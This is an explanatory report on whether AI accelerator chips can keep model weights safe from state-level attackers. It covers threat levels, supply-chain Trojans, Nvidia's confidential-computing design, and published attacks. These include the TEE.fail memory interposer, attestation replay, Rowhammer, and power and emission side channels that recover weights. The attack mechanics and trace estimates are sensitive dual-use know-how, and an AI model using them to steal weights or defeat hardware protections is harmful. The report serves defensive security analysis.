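# AI accelerator chips that resist state attackers, and whether classified assurance can be built into commercial GPUs

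## What is being protected, and against whom?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known examples, and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A trained model is a file containing the billions or trillions of numbers produced by training, called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without paying for the training and without any restrictions the developer put on its use.

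Most work on keeping model weights secret concerns networks, passwords and staff. But an accelerator needs the weights in readable form to use them, and a few governments have the money and patience to attack the chip itself. These governments also have long experience defending their own cipher equipment against similar attacks, and they keep some of what they have learned classified. Could a commercial chip withstand an attack by such a government, and could that classified knowledge help?

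### Inside the package

A data-centre GPU is a package of several pieces of silicon mounted close together on one base. The main piece is the compute die, which contains thousands of arithmetic units and a small amount of very fast memory to feed them. Some recent accelerators have two such dies. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the compute die hold the model's weights while it runs. Electrical links connect the package to other accelerators and to the host, the ordinary server processor that sends it work. Small control processors on the chip run firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and manages its memory and power. A small but important block, the root of trust, holds the chip's identity keys and checks the firmware before it runs. The chip can use those keys to produce an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software is running. A remote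 party can check this statement before sending anything sensitive.

The weights start on disk, where they are easy to encrypt. To run the model, the host reads them into its own memory and sends them over a link to the accelerator, which stores them in HBM. The compute die then fetches them from HBM piece by piece. A large model does not fit in one accelerator's HBM, which holds between tens and a few hundred gigabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that puts GPT-4's weights in the terabytes. Operators therefore spread the model over many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results and, during training, changes to the weights.

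Encryption can cover most of this route. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI laboratories, describes an arrangement in which data arrive encrypted from their origin, only the accelerator decrypts them, and it encrypts them again before sending anything back to the host. This keeps the weights unreadable on the host, where an attacker who controlled the operating system could otherwise take them without a hardware attack. The weights are still unencrypted in the compute cores and the accelerator's memory during computation, because the arithmetic units work on unencrypted numbers.

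A threat model can place HBM inside or outside the protected zone. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that some threat models for GPUs treat memory inside the package as trusted, as if it were part of the compute die, because an attacker can no longer tap a wire running across the circuit board. That assumption is reasonable against an attacker with basic tools and a few hours, but it needs support when the attacker is a laboratory prepared to open the package.

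### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them. Its engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language and buy some ready-made circuit blocks from outside firms. Commercial design software, available from very few companies, turns the description into a physical layout. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the layout onto silicon. Separate memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant joins the pieces, and another company mounts the package on a board and builds a server around it. The server is then shipped to the operator, who installs it. Firmware updates continue for years afterwards.

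These parties have different opportunities to tamper. The supplier of a circuit block sees little beyond that block but can hide something in it. The design software processes the whole design, and the foundry holds the complete layout. A server assembler can hardly alter the silicon but can add or swap a component on the board, as can anyone who handles the crate in transit. Nevo's later policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, asks the US Department of Commerce to map the whole route component by component, down to shipping lanes and handling procedures, to find where someone could tamper. The need to request such a map suggests that any one buyer can see little of the route.

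### Three attacks and two aims

A side channel is an unintended leak of information through a device's physical behaviour, such as the power it draws, its electromagnetic emissions or the time it takes. A circuit's power use depends on how much switching goes on inside it, which depends on the data it is processing, so a recording of the power reveals some information about the data. The US government calls the study and control of such emissions TEMPEST. According to RAND, the US has known about the problem since the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on it appeared in 1985. The attacker does not always need to be in the room, as Lee and colleagues describe attacks that used a processor's own power-monitoring software instead of a probe.

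Many experts think nobody could extract a full set of weights through side channels, because these leak data slowly and the weights are enormous. But a slow leak could still expose an encryption key, which is commonly 32 bytes long. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 30 billion times as much. An attacker who obtains the key and an encrypted copy of the weights can decrypt them.

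Physical tampering requires possession of the device, or at least time alone with it. An attacker may disturb the chip, for instance with a laser pulse or a brief fault in its power supply, so that it skips a step such as a security check. The attacker may also open the package and read values off the internal wiring. Tamper resistance makes such an intrusion hard, tamper evidence leaves signs of it afterwards, and tamper response makes the device react, for example by erasing its keys. According to RAND, penetrating protected hardware is difficult and probably confined to large organisations that practise it at scale, but well within the abilities of skilled state actors.

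An attacker who alters a chip before delivery does not have to break into it later. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture. It might leak data, corrupt results or disable the chip. Lee and colleagues point out that a carefully designed Trojan acts only under rare conditions, so the ordinary tests that manufacturers run on finished chips do not detect it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker at this stage can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The root of trust and the encryption engine are also circuits, so the same attacker could have altered them.

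All three can serve theft. The other aim is sabotage, which the 2024 RAND report does not cover because Nevo and colleagues considered only ways of stealing weights. Later work also covers sabotage. The *Sprint* proposal names theft, malicious modification and sabotage, and the draft standard aims to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality.

A thief has to get terabytes out of the building, or else a key and an encrypted copy, so a defender can watch or narrow the exits. A saboteur doesn't have to take anything out, and may not need to change much either. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to a model's parameters drastically altered its predictions. A Trojan that makes chips fail on a given day sends nothing out, so a data centre could be excellent at preventing theft and have almost no defence against such a Trojan.

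The techniques and know-how behind a model are also valuable, but no chip can protect them. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal them in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, covers them.

### The attacker

Nevo and colleagues sorted hostile operations into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each one.

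| Level | Operations it is meant to thwart | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
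| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The attacker's staff grows tenfold and its budget a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The change in its knowledge is more awkward for a chip designer, because a defence based on the published literature is aimed at what this attacker could do some years ago. The billion-dollar budget also understates the attacker's means, since it excludes infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades and can reuse. Security engineers often express the strength of a defence as the cost of breaking it, but Nevo and colleagues caution that one more operation may cost a state far less than that figure.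 The leading states can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful at SL5. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, gives a sense of the effort involved. According to one press account that RAND cites, the planners first attacked five vendors and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the building.

The draft standard describes this adversary in almost the same words, as operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, on the reasoning that a rival state would then have every incentive to steal or sabotage the models.

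The scale rests on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, six of them national security officials in government. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about states, and side-channel attacks were among the subjects that divided them most. They disagreed even more about defence. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The figures in the table are therefore best read as orders of magnitude. The definitions are also worded more cautiously for SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

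In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5 could not be reached at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. The task force behind the draft standard wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Current practice seems far from that level. The speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but noted that no company says so publicly.

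### A feature, and the evidence for it

Some chips have a security feature that blocks any firmware lacking the manufacturer's signature, and a buyer can test it in a minute by offering the chip unsigned firmware. The draft standard asks for roughly this kind of test. Buyers should check a sample of accelerators before acceptance to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations verify correctly and that the chip rejects unsigned code.

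A chip can pass all of those tests and still fail to protect against the attacker described above. The tests do not show whether a well-timed disturbance of the power supply would make the chip skip the signature check, or whether its keys leak through its emissions. A chip with a Trojan could sign a valid attestation, because the attestation covers the chip's identity and firmware but does not measure the circuitry. Finding no tampering in a sample is also weak evidence about the next crate if the attacker can choose which units to alter. Assurance is the evidence that a feature works and is strong enough to resist the attacker in question. It might come from a design review, mathematical proof, skilled people attacking the chip in a laboratory, or records of who handled it during manufacture. A chip can easily have a feature without that evidence, and a specification sheet lists only the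 features.

Classified assurance rests on something a government keeps secret, and the kind of secret matters. It may be a design, such as a way of detecting intrusion; Nevo's *Sprint* proposal mentions that the US government has declined to share some anti-tamper technology. It may be a requirement, such as the maximum signal strength a device may emit. It may be a test method, since an opponent who knows how an agency attacks a chip also learns what the agency can do. Or it may be only a test result, such as the fact that a product failed and where it failed.

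A secret design is the hardest of these to put into a commercial product, because anyone can buy the chip. Lee and colleagues note that attackers have been able to recover an entire design by stripping a chip layer by layer and photographing it. A test method can stay in the government's laboratory while the chips are sold, but the customer then receives the result without the evidence for it.

The first question is whether anyone can build an accelerator that would withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. The second is whether anyone could know that a given accelerator would. The second would remain open even if the answer to the first were yes, because a manufacturer might design a sound chip in good faith and still have no way of showing that the foundry sent back the chip it had designed.

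## How much do the security features of current commercial accelerators protect?

The main protection that current AI accelerators offer for model weights is confidential computing, which lets a customer run a program on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read the data. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change its contents. Intel and AMD already offered TEEs in their CPUs when Nvidia added one to its Hopper-generation H100 GPU. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, uses the same basic scheme and encrypts more of the links.

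Nvidia built the feature for companies that rent GPUs from a cloud provider. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists privacy regulation among the main reasons to use it. The feature is therefore meant to keep out the provider, including its administrators and software. An AI laboratory can also use it against an intruder who has taken control of one of its servers.

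### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

To run a confidential job, an Nvidia GPU needs a server whose CPU has a TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Both protect virtual machines, simulated computers that share a real server under the control of a program called the hypervisor. The CPU encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a different temporary key, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. The customer's program and the model weights start out in the confidential virtual machine.

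The operator then switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the H100 locks its memory during the reset and wipes it before handing the chip to the customer, which removes anything the previous user left behind. The wipe matters on shared hardware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, warns that a later tenant may be able to read data left in GPU memory if it isn't cleared properly.

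As the GPU starts up, each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Nvidia has published little about how this works inside the chip, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) from patents, forum posts, open-source drivers and their own experiments on an H100. The chain begins with a separate security chip made by Microchip, on boards that have one, and then passes through three small control processors on the GPU.

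Attestation also lets a virtual machine check the GPU's identity, firmware and settings. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on each H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. At each full reset, the GPU combines this fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign attestations. A verifier in the virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and up to 64 fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The number ensures that an old report can't be reused. The verifier traces the signature back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service for revoked certificates, and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values. A site with no outside connection can do all this locally, though its list of revoked certificates may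 be out of date.

During start-up, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU also agree on a shared secret, using a method that keeps it from eavesdroppers. From that secret they derive the session keys that protect traffic between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, with different keys for different parts of the chip and usually for each direction of traffic. Customer programs can run only after the attestation succeeds.

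The virtual machine can now send the weights to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a patch of ordinary memory that both can reach. The virtual machine encrypts a block of weights and puts it in the buffer. The GPU collects the block, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides also count messages, so a block that an attacker resends fails to decrypt. Blackwell can skip the buffer and encrypt traffic directly on PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its GPUs, if the CPU supports it.

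A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from accessing the protected region. To test how much else it blocks, Gu and colleagues tried to read every control register the host could address on an H100, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned data. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 returned some other value. Nvidia does not document those 1,042 registers, so the team could not determine what they do and asked the company to explain. Confidential mode also turns off the debugging port and the performance counters, and it gives the server's remote-management processor little information beyond the card's general health.

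### Where the weights are unencrypted

On a server with several GPUs, some traffic bypasses the CPU and travels over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Nertney's 2023 paper named both NVLink and PCIe as links that an attacker might tap. It stated that anything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but warned that early software might not support every claim. According to the 2025 edition, NVLink traffic is unencrypted when eight Hopper GPUs serve one virtual machine. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs.

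High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the larger gap. Gu and colleagues confirm that the H100 stores weights there unencrypted, and *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding how weights are laid out in GPU memory, describes the same arrangement on Hopper and Blackwell. Only the chip's control over who may read HBM protects the weights there.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, says the Blackwell B100 does, but it did not measure the chip, which no cloud provider then offered in confidential mode. Nvidia's 2025 white paper announces NVLink encryption on Blackwell but not HBM encryption. It does mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but Nertney had written almost the same sentence about the H100 two years earlier. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights in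 GPU memory as protected, which would be true even if access control were the only protection.

*CloakLM* is probably right. It is more recent than the 2025 study and gives an engineering reason: the GPU fetches weights from HBM on every pass through the model, and encrypting all that traffic would slow the GPU down too much. A clear statement from Nvidia would be better evidence than either paper.

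| Where the weights are | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Link from CPU to GPU (PCIe) | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between GPUs (NVLink) | Unencrypted | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Unencrypted, closed to the host | Probably the same; sources conflict |
| Compute die | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |

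This helps an attacker who can open the package, but not one who has only software access, because the firewall blocks the host whether or not the memory is encrypted.

### Dependence on the CPU

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues identifies a different weakness. Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE, while the standard calls for the accelerator to control both. The GPU's firewall is meant to keep out the host, but the confidential virtual machine is on the trusted side of it. The virtual machine configures the GPU, holds the session keys and can request the contents of protected memory. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine, or defeats the CPU that protects it, gains the same powers. Gu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and cite a dozen papers reporting security flaws in AMD's and Intel's TEEs.

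The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but it accepts the customer's programs from the virtual machine without a comparable check. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to reject unsigned programs too. They also want accelerators to stop an attacker from chaining individually harmless operations to extract the weights, and they write that current products have no mechanism for this.

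An accelerator does not have to rely on the CPU like this. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the host needs no TEE if, as the draft standard calls for, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. Under Nvidia's arrangement, the CPU decrypts the weights and then re-encrypts them for the GPU.

Other companies' accelerators seem to be further behind. *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's as the only accelerator TEE entering the market on a large scale in 2025. That would put AMD's, Google's and Amazon's accelerators among those that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching to a TEE on the CPU. (AMD's SEV is a feature of its CPUs.) Amazon and Google offer confidential computing on their cloud servers. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its staff have no way into a customer's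 machine, promises this in its terms of service and had an outside party check it. This could protect quite well against a dishonest administrator, but a remote customer has less evidence to rely on if the accelerator cannot sign a statement about itself.

### The thousand-dollar attack

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the CPU's half of the arrangement. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. SecurityWeek reported that the parts cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers had released the schematics. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

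The CPU encrypts everything on that connection, but to keep memory fast it uses deterministic encryption, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who can predict some of the values can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to real ones. The researchers used this to recover secret keys, including the keys Intel's processors use to sign attestations, from machines that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. A customer would have had no warning.

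Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out shortly before *TEE.fail*. They also used interposers but worked only with DDR4, an older type of server memory, and Intel (2025) described them as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. *TEE.fail* works with DDR5, the current type, and defeats the latest versions of TDX and SEV-SNP, the TEEs that a confidential Nvidia GPU depends on.

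Nvidia's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, according to the press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. An attacker can therefore take a valid report from one genuine GPU and show it to a customer whose job is running on another GPU with its protection turned off. With a stolen Intel key, the attacker can also forge the CPU's attestation. A model owner who releases the decryption key for the weights whenever both attestations check out would release it to the attacker. The attack does not require breaking a GPU, and it does not depend on the HBM being unencrypted.

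In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged the result and said it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also promised no fix and kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia's position is harder to find, but CyberInsider reported that the researchers notified all three companies of the findings between April and August 2025 and that all three acknowledged them.

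Nvidia cannot dismiss the *TEE.fail* attack as easily as Intel and AMD can. Its white papers put "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope but "basic" ones in scope, so Thiergart and colleagues simplify slightly when they write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. For basic attacks, Nvidia's explicit goal is that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". *TEE.fail* uses an interposer on DDR memory. Nvidia depends on the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's processors to protect DDR memory, and both companies decline to defend that encryption against this attack.

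### Leaks and flipped bits

Gu and colleagues looked for smaller leaks in the traffic between the virtual machine and the H100. They could decode 1,588 types of command that the driver sends to control the GPU. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of these commands but leave most of the bookkeeping data unencrypted. Someone who controls the host can follow the commands' progress and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them by changing this data. In a second test, large memory transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. Neither finding exposes model weights. Gu and colleagues reported both to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data and disguising the timing. They could not assess the route used by CUDA, Nvidia's main programming software, because the relevant parts are closed-source.

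An attacker can also damage a model with a method called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in closely packed rows, and reading the same rows very rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows enough to flip some bits. GPUHammer, published in 2025, applied the method to a GPU. Guo and Tomlinson note that this kind of attack can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. Access control doesn't prevent it, because the attacker reads only their own memory and the bits flip in neighbouring rows.

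A Rowhammer attacker needs to run code on the same GPU as the victim. In the modes that Nvidia's white paper describes as currently supported, a confidential virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs to itself, so no one else's program should be running on them. Shared GPUs outside confidential mode are more exposed. Error-correcting memory, which is common in data centres, repairs isolated bit flips but not every combination of them. A result on one kind of memory does not automatically apply to another, and many graphics cards do not use HBM. For an AI laboratory that doesn't share its GPUs, Rowhammer seems less worrying than the attacks on the CPU.

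### Which attackers this stops

Confidential computing helps protect the weights from an intruder who has taken over a server remotely, or from a dishonest administrator who doesn't tamper with the hardware. Either would first have to find a flaw in the virtual machine or the CPU's TEE, instead of simply reading the weights from the host's memory or copying them from the GPU. Confidential computing also defeats a technician who attaches a recording device to PCIe and, on Blackwell, one who taps NVLink.

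Confidential computing does not reliably stop a skilled person who can touch the server. The equipment for *TEE.fail* costs no more than the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows an amateur, although few amateurs could get into a data centre, take over a server's operating system and carry out the attack. A state might manage all of it by recruiting one maintenance worker. A laboratory that guards its own building well therefore relies on its guards for much of the protection that confidential computing is supposed to give customers of a distant cloud.

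A state can also take chips away and open them. Gu and colleagues count this as out of scope under Nvidia's threat model and describe it as difficult, with a high chance of ruining the chip. That risk deters an attacker who wants the weights in the chip being probed, because they are lost if the chip is ruined. It is much less of a deterrent to an attacker who wants an identity key, because every genuine GPU has one and a state can buy many GPUs and ruin most of them. A single extracted key would let the state sign attestations as a real Nvidia GPU until Nvidia noticed and revoked the certificate. None of the published attacks above has done this, but under its threat model Nvidia does not promise protection against it, or against reading secrets from a chip's power use or emissions.

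RAND's 2024 report recommended confidential computing for its top two security levels, with conditions. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the TEE must protect against physical attack, generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, and run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed. A laboratory could partly meet the key and code requirements by writing careful software for existing chips, but it can add physical protection to a GPU it has already bought only by enclosing it.

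Some of the gaps are mistakes that a manufacturer can correct in firmware or in the next chip. Nvidia could presumably have tied its attestation reports to a particular virtual machine, and the unencrypted bookkeeping has no obvious benefit except compatibility with older software. Hopper may lack NVLink encryption only because Nvidia's engineers asked for the H100's confidential-computing features late in its hardware development. Blackwell added the encryption.

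The larger gaps come from vendors' choices about which attackers to defend against. Intel and AMD chose fast, deterministic memory encryption without defending it against someone with an interposer. Nvidia left HBM unencrypted, on Hopper at least, and excluded anyone able to open the package from its threat model. Those choices make sense for a company selling to hospitals and banks, which mainly fear a curious cloud administrator, but they would be bad for a chip holding weights that a government is prepared to spend a billion dollars to steal.

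Experts on AI security appear to regard physical protection as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, drawing on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing for weights and other key components came fourth in importance, and a separate project, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, came eighth. Laboratories cannot expect vendors to add physical protection in a security update, because vendors do not consider its absence a fault. Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to approach vendors while a new chip is at the architecture stage, since hardware security features take years to develop.

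## Could model weights be read from an accelerator's power use, emissions or timing?

Nvidia's access controls stop other programs from reading the unencrypted weights inside an accelerator, but they cannot stop the chip from leaking information through side channels.

### Why switching circuits leak

A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire, high for a 1 and low for a 0. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 charges the wire, which draws a small pulse of current. Changing it back discharges the wire, and leaving it unchanged takes almost no current. When a circuit overwrites one number with another, its power use therefore depends on how many bits change, which is called the Hamming distance. Replacing 0000 with 1111 changes four bits and takes roughly four times as much charge as replacing it with 0001.

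A changing current also creates a changing magnetic field, so a small coil near the chip can pick up the same information without touching a wire. A coil close to the surface responds mostly to the circuits beneath it, whereas the supply current reflects the combined activity of the whole chip.

Timing leaks information if a circuit takes longer over some values than others. Lee and colleagues explain that accelerators leak little this way because their instructions contain no branches that depend on the data and their arithmetic circuits finish in a fixed number of clock cycles. An attacker may still be able to time each layer of a model, which helps to reveal its architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). Some designs leak more because they save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe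 an attack that used this shortcut to predict a network's classifications. They also describe one that recovered architectural details from delays as a shared GPU switched between customers' programs. Neither attack recovered individual weights, so power and emissions are the greater worry.

### How correlation analysis works

A single recording of a chip's power use or emissions, called a trace, is almost useless because thousands of other circuits switch at the same moment. Correlation analysis overcomes this noise by comparing many traces with a guess at a weight's value.

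Suppose a circuit multiplies a secret weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. The attacker knows the input and the previous total. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker tries each one and calculates how many bits would flip when the new total replaces the old. Repeating this for many inputs gives a list of predictions for each guess. The predictions from the right guess tend to rise and fall with the measured signal, while those from most wrong guesses do not.

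The number of traces needed depends on the correlation, ρ, between the measurements and the predictions from the right guess. With N traces, a wrong guess produces a correlation that scatters around zero by about 1/√N, so the right guess stands out once ρ is several times larger than that. A comfortable margin requires roughly 20/ρ² traces. Noise lowers ρ, which slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. A correlation of 0.01 requires about 200,000 traces, and a correlation of 0.001 requires about 20 million.

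The attack also depends on measuring the calculation at an intermediate stage. The final output of a layer can depend on hundreds of weights, far too many to guess together, but the partial sums along the way depend on one weight or a few. The same method works against encryption keys. AES, the standard cipher, combines the key with the data one byte at a time, so an attacker can test 256 values for each of the 32 bytes in a 256-bit key, about 8,000 guesses, instead of trying 2²⁵⁶ complete keys.

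### What researchers have extracted

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues reported what they believed was the first physical side-channel attack to recover a neural network's weights from a GPU. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers used in devices such as cameras and drones, while the boards ran an image-recognition network. They removed the heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe beside it. They knew the network's architecture and inputs, and had a practice board on which they could set the weights themselves and learn when each one leaked.

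On the Jetson Nano, the team recorded for ten days and then recovered about one weight every six minutes. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, recording took a day, but the attack reached only the first layer. Each partial sum in the later layers depended on four weights, which raised the number of guesses from 256 to about 4 billion. The team judged that extracting the whole network would take more computing power than it had, but no more than a state has. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

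In *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers attacked the Orin Nano's tensor cores, the specialised multiplication units that language models mostly use. Tensor cores do more calculations at once than ordinary GPU cores, which should make any one calculation harder to pick out. But many of these calculations multiply the same weight by different inputs, so the team predicted their combined power use instead of treating all but one as noise. The attack typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 traces. In a favourable case, combining three moments when the same weight was in use reduced this to just over 10,000.

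The second half of *Kraken* describes pointing an antenna at an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The antenna detected leakage from a metre away, through glass. In one test, recordings in which a single weight stayed fixed differed measurably from recordings in which it varied at random. The signal therefore carries some information about the weight, but the test did not show that an attacker could read it. *Kraken* calls this part of the work exploratory and estimates that recovering one 16-bit weight could take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, about 18 trillion. That estimate assumes the attacker can hold the rest of the calculation constant, which might require disturbing the chip with a laser.

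| Work | Device | Access | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Probe beside the chip, heat sink removed | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe beside the chip, heat sink removed | Up to 3 million | 316 weights from one layer |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the exposed chip | Typically 100,000 to 300,000 | All 288 weights of one layer |
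| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | Antenna, no changes to the card | 300,000 | Influence of a single weight detected |

Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for devices outside the data centre, also leaks. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues extracted a network's hyperparameters, the settings that describe its architecture, from one. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined emissions with timing to extract a network's architecture from a GPU. An architecture is worth much less than the weights, but the *BarraCUDA* attack needs it as a starting point. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about extracting users' prompts and the model's output. A laboratory would want to protect the output too, because a rival can use it to train an imitation.

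No one seems to have published an extraction of weights from a data-centre GPU such as the H100, but this is only weak evidence that it can't be done. Academic groups tend to work on cheap boards they can afford to ruin, and a state that had succeeded would have no reason to publish. Academic attacks have also advanced quickly. The first attack of this kind, in 2019, targeted microcontrollers running at 84 MHz or less, and *Kraken* has since recovered weights from a GPU running at 920 MHz.

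### From a small board to a rack

The GPUs in the two Jetson boards have one and eight streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for its processing blocks, while an H100 has more than a hundred. *BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker could locate the blocks on a large GPU and use several probes at once, at a higher cost. The attacker would also have to keep the chip cool. A fan was enough for a Jetson with its heat sink off, but a data-centre GPU uses hundreds of watts and would overheat quickly without proper cooling.

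An antenna outside the rack avoids the cooling problem, but it picks up the mixed emissions of dozens of accelerators running side by side at similar clock speeds. An experiment with one graphics card on a bench does not show whether anyone could separate those emissions.

Language models also make it harder for an attacker to know the inputs. An image-recognition network receives the image more or less directly. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, using a table that is part of the secret weights, so an attacker who types the prompt still does not know which numbers enter the first layer. *Kraken* mostly avoids this problem by assuming that the victim has adapted an openly available model, so only a small set of added weights is secret. That assumption does not hold for a leading laboratory's own model, where the table is secret too.

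Other differences favour the attacker. A laboratory may run the same model, with the same weights, for months. A server that generates text at 50 steps a second runs the model 20 million times in under five days, which matches the largest number of traces used in the Jetson experiments. Processing many users' requests together doesn't hide the weights very well. *BarraCUDA* needed about 300,000 traces when images were processed one at a time, and only about 500,000 when 16 were processed together. Each weight is also applied to more inputs per pass, which the method in *Kraken* could exploit.

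A state can also buy the same accelerator and practise on it for as long as it likes. The fixed schedule that keeps timing leaks small should make traces easier to line up. The trend towards storing weights with fewer bits helps the attacker too, since a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, while *BarraCUDA* had to consider about 35,000 for each 16-bit weight.

On the published evidence, a well-equipped attacker with a probe inside a server could probably recover some weights from a large accelerator, but recovering nearly all of them is a much bigger task.

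### A thousand bits a second

If an attacker obtained 1,000 useful bits a second from an accelerator, copying a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take about 250 years, while copying a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second.

A thousand bits a second is much faster than the Jetson experiments achieved. On the Jetson Nano, *BarraCUDA* recovered about 153,000 bits from ten days of recording, or roughly 0.2 bits a second. This somewhat understates the method's speed, because the same number of longer traces could have covered more layers. At six minutes a weight, the computing for a trillion weights would also take one machine 11 million years, although an attacker can divide the work among many machines.

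A key is an easier target for reasons besides its size. The attacker knows exactly how AES works and can often see the encrypted data. AES handles 16 bytes at a time, so decrypting a terabyte uses the key more than 60 billion times, which gives the attacker many operations to measure. *Kraken* also cites earlier attacks on AES from a distance. In practice, recovering the key could take minutes or weeks rather than a quarter of a second, because the attacker has to collect enough traces to identify each byte.

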